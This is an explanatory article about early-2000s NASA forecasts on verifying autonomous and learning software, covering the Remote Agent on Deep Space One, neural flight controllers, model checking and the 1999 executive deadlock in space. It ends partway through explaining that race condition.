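# Early-2000s predictions about verifying autonomous and learning systems, and what happened

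## What verification meant, and the systems it was meant for

In software engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers mostly do this by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Around 2000, NASA and its partners were building two kinds of software for which this method looked too weak. One was the Remote Agent, an artificial-intelligence program that planned and carried out a spacecraft's activities. It controlled the probe Deep Space One for parts of a week in May 1999. The other was a flight controller for a piloted F-15, with a neural network that would keep learning in flight. Researchers, many of them at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, wrote down how they expected to verify such systems, and their expectations can now be compared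 with a quarter-century of results.

Verification is paired with validation, which means showing that the specification and the system meet the real need. In NASA's shorthand, verification checks that the product is built right, and validation checks that it is the right product. People easily confuse the two. *Survey of NASA V&V Processes/Methods* (Pecheur and Nelson, 2002) gives longer definitions in its summary and reverses them a few pages later.

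### Testing, model checking and proof

Suppose two tasks on a spacecraft share one camera. One photographs asteroids for navigation and the other takes science pictures. A flag in memory is set to "free" or "busy". Each task checks the flag, and if it is "free", the task sets it to "busy", takes its picture and sets it back to "free". The specification is that the two tasks never use the camera at the same time.

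The programmer does not choose when the computer switches between the tasks, but one task nearly always finishes both looking and marking before the other gets its turn. A tester who runs this program many times may therefore see the test pass thousands of times.

Model checking automatically searches every state that a model of the system can reach. The model is an abstraction, a simplified version of the program small enough to analyse. Here each task is about to read the flag, about to mark it, or using the camera, and the flag has two values, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible next step and records the states it has visited. Within four steps it reaches a violation: the first task reads "free", the second task reads "free", the first marks the flag and starts, then the second does the same. The checker reports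 this sequence, which shows the engineer where the fault is.

The repair is to make checking the flag and marking the camera as taken one indivisible step. Theorem proving, in which a person builds a logical proof and a computer checks each step, can show that the repair works. The proof adds the number of tasks using the camera to a second number, which is 1 if the flag reads "free" and 0 otherwise. At the start the total is 0 + 1 = 1. Taking the camera raises the first number by one and lowers the second by one, and releasing it does the reverse. The total therefore stays at 1, so two tasks can never use the camera at the same time.

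That proof holds for any number of tasks. The search cannot handle as many, because $n$ tasks give up to $2 \times 3^n$ states in the original program, or about seven billion for twenty tasks. Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, wrote that the tools of the day could handle several million states, though symbolic checkers, which represent whole sets of states as logical formulas, could handle many more on some systems. He thought proof was suitable only for small designs because it took so much expert labour. He also cautioned that a model checker examines only the model, which may leave out important details, so when it finds no faults "a doubt persists". He valued model checking mainly as a way of finding faults, with much wider coverage than testing.

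Validating the camera program means checking whether the specification itself is adequate. On the real spacecraft, the main engine had to be off during a picture because it shook the camera. A program could satisfy the one-sentence specification and still return blurred images. Someone who knows what the pictures are for has to notice that the specification leaves out the engine requirement.

### Why NASA wanted autonomy

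In the 1990s, ground staff controlled deep-space probes by sending them lists of timed commands. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how staff turned the mission plan into a sequence of dozens or hundreds of commands, often tested it on a simulator, revised it, transmitted it and compared the returning data with their predictions. If the on-board software could not repair a fault, the probe entered a safe mode and waited, for days or weeks if necessary, while staff worked out what to do.

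Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) wrote in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* that large planetary missions such as Galileo and Cassini had ground crews of 100 to 300 people for the whole life of the mission and cost more than a billion dollars each. On a smaller mission, the crew that drove the Sojourner rover on Mars for two months in 1997 grew so tired that it sent wrong commands and missed chances to do science.

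The other difficulty was distance. A radio signal takes up to 20 minutes to reach Mars, and none gets through when a planet is in the way. Cassini had to brake into orbit while hidden behind Saturn, so its engineers wrote software that could switch to the backup engine and restart the manoeuvre without help from Earth. That software worked only for that manoeuvre on that spacecraft, and the designers of the Remote Agent wanted the same ability in a general form.

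In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, launched "faster, better, cheaper", a policy that favoured many small missions, on short schedules and with new technology, over a few large ones. For the Remote Agent's designers this meant a target of under $100 million a mission, two to three years of development and a small ground team. According to NASA's *Enhancing Mission Success* (2000), a review that followed the loss of the agency's 1998 Mars missions, the policy tripled the number of programmes and projects while the civil-service workforce shrank by 24 per cent between 1993 and 1999. About two in three of the missions that pushed the policy's boundaries succeeded. Government Executive's *NASA urged to get serious about 'faster, better, cheaper'* (2001) reported that the agency's inspector general found no written guidance setting out the policy. The policy therefore raised the demand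 for software that could do the work of ground staff, while NASA was losing people who might have checked that software.

### The Remote Agent

Operators gave the Remote Agent goals instead of commands, such as photographing certain asteroids over the coming week and running the engine 90 per cent of the time. Its planner searched for a plan, or schedule of actions, that would meet these goals and fit a written model of the spacecraft. In that model, taking a picture required the camera to be healthy, in its ready mode, and idle just before and after, and the spacecraft to point steadily at the target throughout. The executive carried out the plan. It ran a separate thread, or concurrent strand of the program, for each timeline in the plan, broke activities down into low-level commands, and tried another method when one failed. The third part, Livingstone, did model-based diagnosis, in which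 it compared sensor readings with a description of each component's normal and failed modes, inferred the most likely state of the hardware, and proposed repairs. In one test scenario, the planner had scheduled the camera to go off, but a simulated fault held its switch on. The plan failed, and the planner produced a new one that left the camera running.

### Why testing covered so little

Engineers can test the exact list of commands they are about to send to a spacecraft. The Remote Agent composed its commands in space, so engineers could not test them beforehand.

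Pecheur attributed the difficulty to the way such software works. A conventional controller receives commands from human operators through a channel that testers can also use to feed in a scenario and read the response. An autonomous controller closes the control loop on board, reading the sensors and acting on them without outside commands, so a tester has few ways to steer it into the behaviour being tested. It must also have a response to every combination of events, whereas a conventional system leaves unusual cases to experts on the ground. Ten devices that can each work or fail give 1,024 combinations, and the order of the failures and what the spacecraft was doing at the time add more.

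The Remote Agent's own team could not have tested on that scale. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the high-fidelity testbeds, the ground replicas that included real flight hardware. At that rate, 1,024 cases would take nearly eight years. They therefore ran hundreds of variations on lower-fidelity simulators, some of them several times faster than real time, and used the replicas only for the expected course of the mission and a few safety checks.

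This worked better than expected from the arithmetic, turning up more than 800 bugs in six months, but it missed some faults. The planner's test generator made sure that every pair of parameter values occurred together in some test. Covering pairs could not reliably find one failure, which depended on three quantities at once: the time the engine needed to start, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn between the two.

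A concurrent program can pass a test and later fail the same test, because the same inputs can lead to different behaviour if the computer switches between threads at a different moment. The planner's lead developer, Nicola Muscettola, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without encountering the timing fault that halted it in space.

Ordinary flight software already had this problem. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, Lowry describes how the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission lost science data to unexplained resets. A high-priority process was waiting for a low-priority weather process, which couldn't finish because a medium-priority process kept the processor busy. A watchdog timer then ran out and restarted the system. Engineers later concluded that no amount of testing from the outside would have found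 the fault. Duplicating systems, the usual safeguard in aerospace, also does little to protect against design errors. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the same number overflowed in both the main system and its backup, and the rocket was lost.

Lowry thought that aerospace software could already not be tested completely, having grown from 3,000 lines of code on Voyager in 1977 to 160,000 on Pathfinder. He expected autonomy to multiply the possible paths through a program by further orders of magnitude. The hidden timing faults were therefore an existing problem that autonomy made worse, while the closed loop and the need to respond to every combination of events were much more specific to autonomous systems.

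### Neural flight controllers, fixed and learning

A neural flight controller was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. If a rudder sticks or a control surface breaks off, the aircraft no longer responds in the way its control software was designed for. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) describes a system in which neural networks supply the control software with up-to-date stability coefficients, numbers that describe how the aircraft responds. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on the same programme, expected such controllers to cope with both slow deterioration and sudden catastrophe, but thought them safe to use only if someone could verify them.

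A neural network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by numbers called weights, $w_i$, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, for instance $y = \tanh(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)$. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

In a fixed network, which NASA's papers call "pre-trained", the weights do not change after training. The F-15 system had one, trained using a model of the aircraft. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can work out what the output should be and measure the error. A repeatable output can still be wrong, however. Mackall and colleagues warn that a low average error does not prove adequate training across all flight conditions, and they recommend checking between the data points for unexpected jumps.

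An online-learning network's weights keep changing while the aircraft flies, so the network may later compute something different from what it computed when it was tested. Mackall and colleagues wrote mainly about networks with fixed weights and left online-learning networks to research then under way. They also treated networks that train without a teacher as networks whose weights never settle. But a network can train without a teacher and then have its weights frozen, and verification depends on whether they are frozen.

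All this affected whether anyone could use the software outside an experiment. Certification means that an authority formally accepts a system as safe enough to operate, and for airborne software it was based on demanding written guidelines. Pecheur and Nelson found that NASA had flown model-based and AI software mostly on experimental missions, which they attributed to the difficulty of verifying it to NASA's standards and the aviation guidelines.

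### Main projects, 1997–2009

- **1997:** Researchers at Ames apply a model checker to the Remote Agent's executive. In May, Broderick (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, proposes a way to verify a neural flight controller.
- **October 1998:** Deep Space One launches from Cape Canaveral.
- **May 1999:** The Remote Agent controls Deep Space One in two runs, between 17 and 21 May.
- **2000:** Ames and Carnegie Mellon University have a translator that turns Livingstone's models into input for a model checker. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center use it on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars.
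- **2001–2002:** Ames prepares a new version of Livingstone for the X-37, an experimental spaceplane, where it is to diagnose faults without acting on them.
- **2002:** Tools for checking diagnosis software follow, for a planned successor to the space shuttle; Nelson and Pecheur, in *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle*, describe two of them. In June, Mackall and colleagues complete their guide to verifying neural networks.
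- **October 2006:** Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, presents methods for certifying learning flight controllers, and calls them a partial solution.
- **2009:** NASA's likely launch date, as of 2002, for a robot that would bring back Martian soil and rock. Lowry thought its software could be 100 times more complex than that of the Mars Climate Orbiter, lost a few years before. The mission did not fly.

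## What researchers forecast between 1988 and 2005

### A limit on how badly a system can perform

The earliest forecast, Rushby's *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988), came eleven years before the Remote Agent flew. SRI International, a Californian research institute, produced the report after NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia hired it to study how to judge the quality of AI software. AI software then mostly meant expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules gathered from human specialists. Rushby quoted Green and Keyes's complaint that customers did not ask for verification because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because customers did not ask.

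Expert systems usually had no specification to check against. If a program diagnoses faults in an engine, its users may not find out whether it was right until someone takes the engine apart. Testers often compared such programs with people instead. One evaluation compared MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, with nine people, from students to faculty members. A panel of specialists, who did not know which recommendations were the program's, judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's correct and no more than 62.5 per cent of any person's. MYCIN had matched the doctors, but the score did not show how harmful its wrong answers could be.

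Rushby therefore wanted two specifications. The desired competency is how well the program should perform, often "as well as an expert", and it may have to stay vague. The minimum competency is how badly the program may perform, and developers can often state that exactly. His example was an SRI program that planned how to load an army division's equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could define the best loading plan. But an aircraft dropping tanks by parachute has to stay balanced while the load moves, and a separate program can calculate the centre of gravity at every stage and reject any plan that takes it outside the limits.

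He suggested that guarantees of this kind might decide whether people used AI for serious work, and that evidence of good average performance might matter less. This seemed to imply that the software with the strictest requirements should behave least like AI. He had no failure data to support his argument because, as far as he could tell, nobody had collected it systematically for any AI program. He thought it rash to assume that the formulas for predicting failures in ordinary software would also work for AI.

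For critical uses, Rushby wanted developers to abandon rule sets that weren't based on a causal model. The Remote Agent, which used written models of the spacecraft, later came much closer to what he wanted. He also asked whether some tasks needed AI at all. In one comparison on 453 hailstorms, an expert system's severity forecasts scored 0.38 on a correlation measure, and a simple weighted sum of the radar evidence scored 0.36. A weighted sum is far easier to analyse, so a developer might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy.

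### A button beside the debugger

In 2000 model checking was still a job for specialists. According to Pecheur, most of the work lay in preparing the model, which meant rewriting the program in the model checker's own language and then removing enough detail to keep the state space small. Software could do the rewriting, but researchers had not yet turned their theories of abstraction into useful tools. Pecheur predicted that developers would definitely use the model checker if it became "just another button" next to the debugger. Scoring this prediction requires checking whether model checkers became that easy to use and, if so, whether developers used them.

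He was less hopeful about systems that change their own behaviour after launch, and proposed that they verify each change on board before adopting it. A spacecraft would have to do this while operating, with little spare time or memory.

### The Asilomar workshop

In December 2000 Pecheur and Willem Visser, of the Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science (RIACS) at Ames, and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon organised a workshop at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They invited 42 people, half of them from NASA. Twenty-eight worked on verification and 14 on autonomous or adaptive systems. The organisers' report, *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* (2001), is the fullest record of what researchers expected at the time.

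On the first day, people who were building such systems gave talks, which Visser and Pecheur summarise in slides that share the report's title, *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems*. Muscettola, who had recently worked on the Remote Agent, said that AI software was still traditional software. Don Soloway of Ames, who was working on a neural flight controller, warned that the mathematics of stability was years behind the controllers engineers had already demonstrated. Rodger Knaus, who studied neural networks for highway uses such as detecting sleepy drivers, pointed out that some of them would run billions of times, often enough for rare errors to appear.

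On the second day the participants split into groups. Fourteen of the 16 people in the group on systems with many interacting parts were verification specialists, and one participant complained that they had spent the whole time justifying formal methods, the mathematical techniques of verification, to the other two. The session on adaptive systems had only nine people, four of them from NASA. The workshop's forecasts about neural networks therefore came from a few hours' discussion among a small group, though the organisers sent the draft to all the participants for comment.

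#### Fixed networks

The group thought the best methods then available for verifying fixed networks were statistics and black-box testing. It found them unsatisfying because neither could guarantee stability or show that the tests had covered enough. When a test failed, engineers could seldom identify which part of the network was responsible. They also had little to verify a network against, because people mostly use learning controllers for systems they can't model well.

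As part of the answer, engineers would train a network, analyse its learned function for regions where it behaved in much the same way, and test each region. If the network failed, they would retrain it and repeat the analysis.

The group also worried that a network often has no good way to detect when it is outside its range of expertise. They recommended wrappers, which are conventional code around the network that keeps it from operating outside that range. A wrapper is a kind of runtime monitor, a simple component that checks a running system and acts when the system crosses a limit. Rushby's check on the loading plans is similar in that engineers can verify the small checking program even if they cannot verify the large one. Workshop participants had the same idea for planners. A fast but fallible search would produce the plan, and a model checker would examine it before anyone relied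 on it.

A more ambitious suggestion was to fit a different kind of function to the data, one that might be easier to analyse than a neural network. One speaker had described a method that approximates a function with hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions). On each flat piece, the output has the form $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n + b$. If the inputs lie in a region with flat sides, the largest and smallest outputs occur at its corners, so an engineer can check a finite number of corners instead of infinitely many points. The group hoped that a network built from such pieces could be flexible enough to be useful and simple enough for formal guarantees of safety.

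#### Networks that keep learning

Everyone in the group agreed that online-learning networks were much harder to verify. They discussed three options:

- keep verifying the network as it changes, as Pecheur had proposed;
- verify the network before use, then prove that learning can never take it from a safe condition to an unsafe one;
- prove that every network with a certain structure is safe, whatever data it learns from.

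Each option is difficult for a different reason. Continuous verification needs a method fast enough to keep up with the learning. A proof that learning stays safe needs a definition of "safe" that applies to all the weights the network might reach. Certifying a whole structure would take only one proof, but it would have to cover every possible setting of the weights, including many that no sensible training would produce. The group also thought engineers might have to restrict the learning, for instance by limiting how fast the weights could change.

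The group then raised a more basic objection, that the problem may be "unsolvable as stated". If part of a wing breaks off, the network needs time to learn how the damaged aircraft responds, and the aircraft may be unstable in the meantime. No learning method can therefore be sure of meeting a specification that requires safety at every moment. An easier specification would let the aircraft leave the set of safe states after a failure, provided it returned within a fixed time. The group did not know whether this would be acceptable, and concluded that nobody really understood what to require of an online-learning system.

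Slow wear was easier to handle than sudden damage because a network that learned continuously could gradually adapt to it. But the network might still forget how to respond to conditions it had not encountered recently.

#### At least twenty years

The workshop report ends with an estimate from another meeting at Ames, the first workshop of the High Dependability Computing Consortium. A working group on formal methods at that meeting called the verification of autonomous and adaptive systems a long-term problem with "at least a 20 year horizon". Pecheur and colleagues date the meeting to January 2000, but Visser and Pecheur's slides date it to January 2001, so the twenty years ended in 2020 or 2021.

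The words "at least" make this a cautious forecast. An earlier solution would have proved it wrong, but it did not promise a solution by any date. Pecheur and his co-organisers presented it as an independent judgement that agreed with their own. It may have been less independent than they suggested, since 16 of the 42 people at Asilomar came from Ames, where the other meeting took place. The organisers were hardly more confident about ordinary software, writing that it was unclear whether current techniques could successfully verify even that.

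### Lowry's error model

In 2002 Lowry reasoned that the worst errors come from interactions nobody intended, and used the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its legs unfolded 1.5 kilometres above the ground, and the jolt set a flag in memory that meant "touched down". The software began checking the flag at 30 metres and, because it was already set, most probably shut off the engines.

If every module of a program interacted with every other, the number of interactions would grow with the square of the program's size. Real programs do better. The engineer Barry Boehm had collected data on how software costs rise with size, and from these Lowry took an exponent of 1.2, or 1.1 for organisations with mature working methods. He divided the code into modules of 100 lines and set the scale by assuming 0.4 critical errors at 100,000 lines, based on recent missions that included Pathfinder, the Polar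 Lander and the Mars Climate Orbiter. With $S$ for the number of lines, the expected number of critical errors is

$$E = 0.4 \times \left(\frac{S}{100{,}000}\right)^{1.2}$$

The size of the modules cancels out. Each doubling of the code multiplies the expected number of errors, $E$, by $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3. $E$ is $0.4 \times 2.3 \approx 0.9$ at 200,000 lines and $0.4 \times 10^{1.2} \approx 6.3$ at a million. If the errors occur independently, the chance of having none is $e^{-E}$, which is about 40 per cent at 200,000 lines and 0.2 per cent at a million. Lowry concluded that, without better tools and methods, a mission with more than 200,000 lines would have a low chance of being free of critical errors.

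The flight code for later Mars missions was far larger than that. Communications of the ACM reported that it more than doubled with each successive mission. Published line counts differ for the Curiosity rover, which landed in August 2012. Military Aerospace's *NASA JPL selects Coverity to find defects in 2 million lines* (2012) gives more than two million, while a slide that Durusau copied from a talk by Gerard Holzmann, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives 3.8 million. Lowry listed the sizes of the four older systems in the table below, and the last column applies his formula to all of them.

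| Software | Lines of code | Expected critical errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cassini | 32,000 | 0.1 |
| Mars Pathfinder | 160,000 | 0.7 |
| Space Shuttle | 430,000 | 2.3 |
| International Space Station | 1,700,000 | 12 |
| Curiosity, low count | 2,000,000 | 15 |
| Curiosity, high count | 3,800,000 | 31 |

A middle figure of three million lines gives about 24 critical errors, or 17 with the exponent for mature organisations. Curiosity nevertheless landed safely.

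This does not refute the model, partly because Lowry was describing what would happen if tools and methods did not improve, and they did. JPL's engineers ran Coverity, a program that searches source code for likely defects, on the flight software, and Communications of the ACM mentions several other new measures for making the code reliable. Lowry expected analysis tools to reduce errors in proportion to the share they caught, so JPL would have had to catch a little over 98 per cent of them to get from 24 errors down to 0.4. It may have done so, but a single landing is too little evidence to confirm it.

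A mission may also survive a critical error in its code. Pathfinder, one of the missions behind Lowry's starting figure, landed and sent back data despite the timing fault that kept resetting its computer. When Lowry wrote, the Space Station's software was large enough to imply a dozen critical errors, but people could step in when something went wrong.

Lowry said that nobody had validated the model. Its exponent came from data on cost and schedule, and its starting point came from a few missions with well-known software faults. A proper test would compare the errors that engineers found on many missions, before and after launch, with the size of each mission's code. Curiosity does show, however, that the curve was not a limit on how much software NASA could safely fly.

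Lowry also forecast that the Mars sample-return mission would launch, most likely in 2009. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Perseverance rover has been collecting samples since 2021, but that in 2025 NASA ended the project to fetch them, after the estimated cost reached $11 billion. A new team is due to spend 2027 looking for a cheaper way. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission in 2028 and bring the samples to Earth in 2031. Lowry's forecast was wrong by many years, but NASA gave cost as its reason for ending the project, so the delay is not evidence about whether anyone could have verified the software.

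### The claim that enough methods already existed

Pecheur had become much more optimistic by the middle of the decade. In their survey *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, printed in 2005, Menzies and Pecheur (2004) argued that there were already enough "readily-available methods" for verifying AI software and that developers should not be afraid to use such software.

The claim is strongest for software that reasons from written models. Such models are already abstract, so a model checker can often handle them with little extra work. But Menzies and Pecheur acknowledged that writing the properties to check might require people with doctoral-level mathematics, who are scarce and expensive. This weakens the claim that the methods are "readily available".

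For systems that learn, they recommended five checks: testing what the system has learned on data it was not trained on, tracking how its accuracy changes as it receives more data, watching for unfamiliar inputs, seeing whether repeated training gives the same result, and preferring results that a person can read. In one case they cite, a model for estimating the effort of software projects had a correlation of 0.82 on its training data and under 0.25 on data from another project. The checks are useful, but none of them proves that a system will stay safe.

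The gap is clearest in Menzies and Pecheur's example of an aircraft whose left flaps suddenly freeze. The analyst would have to predict how quickly the controller learns and whether it would "adapt fast enough to save the plane". They suggested feeding the controller existing data in many random orders, or artificial data. Either would give an idea of how fast it usually learns, but the group at Asilomar had wanted to know whether anyone could guarantee safety while it was learning.

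They also described a version of the wrapper from Asilomar, with a detector that compares new flight data with the data a learning system has already handled. In a simulator, the detector classified the data from one type of failure as mostly familiar and much of the data from another as well outside the familiar range. If the data were too unfamiliar, the system could hand control to the pilot or, in an emergency, trigger the ejector seat.

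The survey was right if verification means gathering evidence about AI software and finding faults in it, because developers had many ways to do both. Its claim is much bolder if verification has to satisfy an authority that the software is safe enough to operate, and that claim is best tested against certification decisions.

### The forecasts

Each forecast is followed by what would count against it.

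1. **1988.** Rushby: people will accept AI in critical work on the strength of guarantees about its worst behaviour, more than on evidence of how well it usually performs. Authorities that accepted such software on its average performance alone would count against this.
2. **2000.** Pecheur: developers will use a model checker once it is as convenient as a button beside the debugger. A convenient tool that developers ignored would count against it.
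3. **2000.** The Asilomar group: online-learning networks are much harder to verify than fixed ones, and guaranteeing their safety at every moment may be impossible. A proof of safety that covered sudden damage, without allowing any time for recovery, would count against this.
4. **2000.** The Asilomar group: the ways forward for online learning are continuous verification, a proof that learning stays safe, or certification of a whole class of networks. The list would prove a poor guide if none of these got a learning system into service, or if something else did.
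5. **2000.** The Asilomar group: networks need wrappers to keep them within the range they have learned. Networks that operated safely in critical roles without any such protection would count against it.
6. **2000.** The Asilomar group: some kinds of learned function may be simple enough to analyse for formal guarantees of safety, and still be useful. This fails if the functions that engineers can analyse turn out too limited for real tasks.
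7. **2000 or 2001.** The working group at Ames: verifying autonomous and adaptive systems will take at least twenty years. A general solution before 2020 would refute it.
8. **2002.** Lowry: without better tools, critical errors will grow slightly faster than the size of the code, and few missions with more than 200,000 lines will be free of them. Error counts from many missions that showed no such growth, after allowing for better tools, would count against this.
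9. **2002.** Lowry: a mission to bring back Martian samples will launch, most likely in 2009. It did not.
10. **2004.** Menzies and Pecheur: enough methods for verifying AI software already exist. Authorities that kept refusing to certify such software for want of a method would count against it.

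## Model checking the Remote Agent's executive, before and after its deadlock in space

In April and May 1997, researchers at Ames applied a model checker to part of the Remote Agent's executive and found five errors. In May 1999, an error of the same form as one of those five stopped the executive in space. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the 1997 study and a second search by their group over the weekend after the failure.

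### The 1997 study

The bottom layer of the executive was ESL, an extension of the programming language Lisp that provided services for running many tasks at once. The mission-specific tasks and the program that ran plans sat on top of it. The researchers studied only the bottom layer.

A task often needed some condition to hold while it ran, such as the camera being on, and another task might need the opposite. Each task had to lock a condition in a shared table before trying to bring it about. A separate database recorded which conditions actually held on the spacecraft. If a switch tripped and the camera lost power, the lock table and the database would no longer match. A background task called the daemon slept until either changed, then compared the two and interrupted any task that relied on a condition that had failed.

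The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in the input language of Spin, a model checker from Bell Labs. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. They made these cuts by judgement and did not prove that the smaller model kept all the program's errors, so it may have missed some. Every error they did find in the model was also an error in the Lisp.

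They checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends, which they wrote as an assertion at the end of each task. The second was that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it will stop, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it. In Spin's logic the second property is

$$\Box(\text{condition broken} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{tasks informed})$$

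where $\Box$ means "at every moment" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". The formula sets no deadline. An executive that took a week to stop a task would satisfy it, so even a perfect result would have left open whether the daemon was fast enough for a spacecraft.

One of the five errors broke the first property and three broke the second. The fifth was a harmless inefficiency in which some code ran twice. The four serious errors all came from tasks interleaving in ways the programmers had not expected. In the one that broke the first property, a task had finished its work and was about to release its lock when the condition failed and the daemon interrupted it. The task then ended with the lock still in place, which could block any other task that needed a conflicting condition. The programmers had arranged for a task to release its locks if it was interrupted, but this protection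 covered all the code except the lines that released the locks.

Spin needed very little computing power for this. The models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and each check took between half a second and 20 seconds and used 2 to 7 megabytes of memory. The work took people much longer, with about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks to build the model and about one week to do the checking.

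Modelling the 3,000 lines took 12 person-weeks, or 250 lines per person-week. At that rate, Mars Pathfinder's 160,000 lines would have taken about 12 person-years, if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. The abstraction took judgement, and the translation was slow because Lisp can express much that Spin's language cannot. The group responded by starting to develop software for both jobs, including Java PathFinder, which at that time translated Java programs into Spin's input language.

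The Remote Agent's programmers said that testing would probably not have found these errors, and that one of them exposed a major design flaw. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, count 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, of which 100 concerned the executive, and say that ESL accounted for a negligible number. This fits the programmers' view of testing but doesn't prove it, because testing may have been poor at finding errors in ESL or the model checking may already have removed most of them.

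### What the tests had covered

The team formally qualified the Remote Agent for flight through testing, without relying on model checking. Because the Remote Agent was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for ordinary flight software. Over six months, four engineers working half-time designed and ran the tests and analysed the results. The last column of this table gives the number of tests multiplied by the number of software releases on which the team repeated them.

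| Where the tests ran | Tests | Releases | Runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unix workstations (planner only) | 269 | 6 | 1,614 |
| Low-fidelity simulators | over 300 | 6 | over 1,800 |
| Medium-fidelity testbed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| High-fidelity testbed | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Deep Space One's main testbed | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Accounts differ on how many faults all this turned up. Nayak and colleagues reported more than 800 bugs in six months, while Havelund and colleagues reported 100 to 200 in 18 months. The 580 problem reports fall between the two. Some of the difference may come from what people counted, since Nayak and colleagues say developers often fixed bugs without filing a report.

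The timing fault that later stopped the executive never appeared in these tests, which included more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. But 300 hours without the fault could not rule out a substantial risk of failure on a two-day flight. If the fault occurs at random, at a constant rate of $r$ times an hour, the chance of not seeing it in 300 hours is $e^{-300r}$. If $r$ is one in a hundred, that chance is $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. The tests therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than one failure in 100 hours. At that rate, a two-day flight would have a 38 per cent chance of failing.

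Even this calculation assumes that the fault was as likely on the ground as in space. The order in which threads run depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing, and Havelund and colleagues say that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the fault occurred. Most of the runs also used simulators with different processors or simplified spacecraft software.

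The flight team later recognised another weakness in the tests. Each part of the Remote Agent consisted of a general reasoning engine and a model of the spacecraft. The team chose tests to exercise the models and expected them to test the engines too. This was reasonable for engine code that people had used for years with many different models, but some of the executive's code was new.

### Five days in May

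The team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day experiment. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space One asked for changes, because they were worried about the camera's temperature and needed the spacecraft to stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team cut the experiment to two days. On 6 May an unrelated fault put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. With only one week left for the experiment, the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

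A message confirming that the Remote Agent was in control arrived at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Almost at once, the team was surprised to see the planner searching for its first plan along a different path from the one it had taken in rehearsal, and backtracking much more. They believed that conditions on board were practically the same. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later discovered that the file of asteroids to photograph was different on the spacecraft, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

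The run then went well for most of a day. The Remote Agent made a new plan after a simulated camera fault, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids, and started the ion engine. At around seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, though the rest of the Remote Agent was still running and the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The team used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to investigate, then ended the run. By then the experiment had met about 70 per cent of its objectives.

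By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause and written a patch. Overnight it designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives, and tested the run and the patch together in about ten hours. On Wednesday the managers accepted the new run but refused to send the patch, saying it needed more testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

Refusing the patch was consistent with how the team had handled changes for months. Since January, a board of senior members had voted on each proposed change to the code, because every change meant repeating tests and there was less and less time to run them. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often chose to leave a known bug in place and plan the flight to avoid it.

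Testing could have shown whether the patch broke something else, but it could hardly have shown that the patch prevented the deadlock, because the unpatched program had also passed thousands of runs without deadlocking. A model checker could have distinguished the two versions because it can search for the order of events that caused the deadlock instead of waiting for it to occur in a test.

During the six-hour run on Friday 21 May, a message about the state of the ion engine failed to reach the Remote Agent, and the team never determined why. The Remote Agent therefore had the wrong state recorded for the engine, but this did no harm, and the experiment met the rest of its objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes some of the simulated faults. In one, the Remote Agent correctly traced the problem to a sensor instead of the device the sensor was measuring.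 In another, a thruster stuck in the "off" position, and the Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

### How two tasks came to wait for each other

The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two threads happen to run in a certain order. It led to a deadlock, in which two threads wait for each other and neither can continue.

The two threads took turns. The first waited for event 1, did some work and signalled event 2. The second waited for event 2, did some work and signalled event 1. Each signal added one to that event's counter and woke any thread that was asleep waiting for the event. If no thread was asleep waiting for it, the computer did not save the wake-up for later.

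The programmers had added the counters because they knew an event might arrive while a thread was busy. Each thread kept a copy of the counter's value from the last event it had handled and compared it with the current value before going to sleep. If the two differed, an event had arrived in the meantime, and the thread carried on without sleeping.

This left a gap between comparing the numbers and going to sleep. Suppose both counters and both threads' copies are at 4, and the second thread is about to signal event 1.

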